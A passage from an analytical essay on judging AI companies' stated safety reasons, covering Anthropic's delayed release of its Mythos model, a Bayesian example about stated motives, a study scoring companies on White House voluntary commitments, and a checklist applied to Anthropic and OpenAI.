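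These facts suggest that safety was a genuine reason, and probably the main one, for restricting the model's hacking abilities. They are much weaker evidence of why an auditor who only wanted to read contracts had to wait until June. Anthropic may have needed the time to build safeguards, to obtain chips, or both, and if chips were part of the reason, its explanation was true but incomplete.

Thompson sympathizes with the cynics but thinks Anthropic believes what it says. He thinks its safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". He calls it a "beautiful coincidence" that the resulting policies are so good for business. If he is right, a reader can accept that Amodei is sincere and still doubt that concern for safety alone would have led to the same decision.

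### How much a stated reason should change a reader's mind

A reader can estimate how much to learn from a company's statement by asking how likely the company would have been to make it even if it were false. If 200 companies restrict a model, 100 mainly for safety and 100 mainly because they lack chips, a reader who hasn't yet heard from any of them has even odds of guessing a company's reason.

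Suppose 95 of the safety-minded companies say they are acting for safety, and 80 of the companies short of chips say the same because it sounds better than admitting to poor planning. Of the 175 companies that cite safety, 95 (54%) mean it. Hearing a company cite safety should therefore raise the reader's estimate that it is sincere by only four percentage points, from 50% to 54%.

Suppose the reader learns that a company kept the unblocked version restricted even after selling a blocked version to everyone. Perhaps 70% of the safety-minded companies would do this, and 20% of the others, if only to avoid looking foolish. A safety-minded company is therefore 3.5 times as likely to do it. About 66 of the 95 safety-minded companies remain, along with 16 of the 80 others, so the probability that the company is safety-minded rises to about 81%.

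Evidence can also lower the probability. It would drop to about 68% if the price fell sharply just as the public got access, and if such a fall was twice as likely under scarcity.

These percentages are invented, and a real company can have both motives at once. A price cut and a report of new chips may also reflect a single event, in which case they should count as one piece of evidence. But the example shows that the statement carried so little information because companies in either position would have made it. If only 20 of the companies short of chips had been willing to cite safety falsely, the statement alone would have raised the probability to 83%. Penalties for false statements can therefore make honest ones more believable.

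### Scoring companies on their promises

Researchers can also judge how far to trust a company by its record. In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that each company had passed. Two researchers separately scored each company on each test. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

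The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment. The paper gives its average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because 11 zeros and five scores short of full marks can't average more than about 21%.

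These scores measure what companies published, which is not always what they did. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce them. Meta earned the child-protection point by partnering with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show whether any company behaved differently because of its promise.

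In one commitment, companies promised to prioritise research on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. The test is whether a company supported such research, so a company could pass while giving it a tiny fraction of its compute.

Newer scorecards have not solved these problems. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic ranking of what developers disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, although changes to the questions and the list of companies make the two years hard to compare. Developers were especially secretive about training compute and how people used their models after release, which outsiders would need to know to check a company's stated priorities. The campaigners who scored OpenAI's restructuring had an easier task because they could compare the company's conduct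 with a signed memorandum.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as proof, and that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months.

### The case for letting companies explain themselves

Some facts have to stay secret. Wang and colleagues accept that a company that described exactly how it protects its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them. But every security test in their study was passed by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves much.

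Outsiders also lack context. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine reasons he saw to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. They included heavy internal spending on compute to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy needed flexibility, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled three other items better. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company has sometimes had to act as it did because of legitimate considerations that the public can't easily see. That is plausible, but any company could give the same explanation for any decision.

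The best defence of self-reporting is that critics can compare a company's conduct with its published explanation. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, accuses the company of failing to publish an analysis of the model's risks when its own safety policy required one. Whether or not the accusation is fair, the writer could make it only because Anthropic had published the policy. Critics would have less information if companies published nothing until auditors had checked it.

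Amodei has acknowledged the main weakness in Anthropic's own explanations. The company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in a September essay quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). He gave this as a reason to let outside evaluators into the company.

### Checks a reader can apply

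Four questions help to judge whether a company's explanation is believable. This section applies them to Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos and to OpenAI's compute pledge.

| | Anthropic: Mythos was too dangerous to release | OpenAI: 20% of compute for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company state it beforehand? | It gave the reason along with the decision, and its condition for general release a week before that release | Yes, when it set up the team |
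| Could evidence show it to be false? | Partly. Partners could test the model's abilities, but Anthropic set no public standard for "highly robust" safeguards | Barely, because OpenAI never explained how to calculate the share |
| Did acting on it cost the company? | Probably, but less if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the public | Apparently much less than it had promised |
| Has an outsider seen the records? | There is no public sign that one has reviewed why the release took until June | There is no public sign of it |

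A company's explanation is easier to believe if the company gave it before acting, because it can't easily have been invented afterwards. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports his claim that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He adds that the company lost its lead in consumer AI as a result. His account may well be true, but the public couldn't compare the reason with the decision while Anthropic was making it.

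Forecasts are easier to test than motives. For example, Anthropic forecast in June that many competitors would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. By October, the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). GLM-5.3 is only one model, and Anthropic made the comparison itself, but competitors and security researchers can check it.

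Losing money makes a company's explanation more believable only if the company could have avoided the loss. Amodei answered Calvin with nine decisions that he said had been commercially expensive, including the Mythos delay, which "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Constantin reports that Amodei counted the delay from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, to June. But the model was in internal deployment for the first six weeks, and almost any new model is tested for some time before release. The delay also cost Anthropic less if it couldn't have served many more customers that spring. Its refusal to sell to Chinese companies is better evidence, because Amodei has put the loss at several hundred million dollars, when that was a significant share of revenue.

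It also helps to compare what a company tells different audiences. Amodei stresses sacrifice when he answers safety campaigners, while Mowshowitz found that the company's share-offering documents played down its willingness to make such sacrifices. Each account suits its audience, since campaigners want caution and investors want profit.

An outsider who sees the records can support a company's explanation or give reasons to doubt it. METR's October review supported Anthropic's conclusion about risk but raised doubts about its monitoring.
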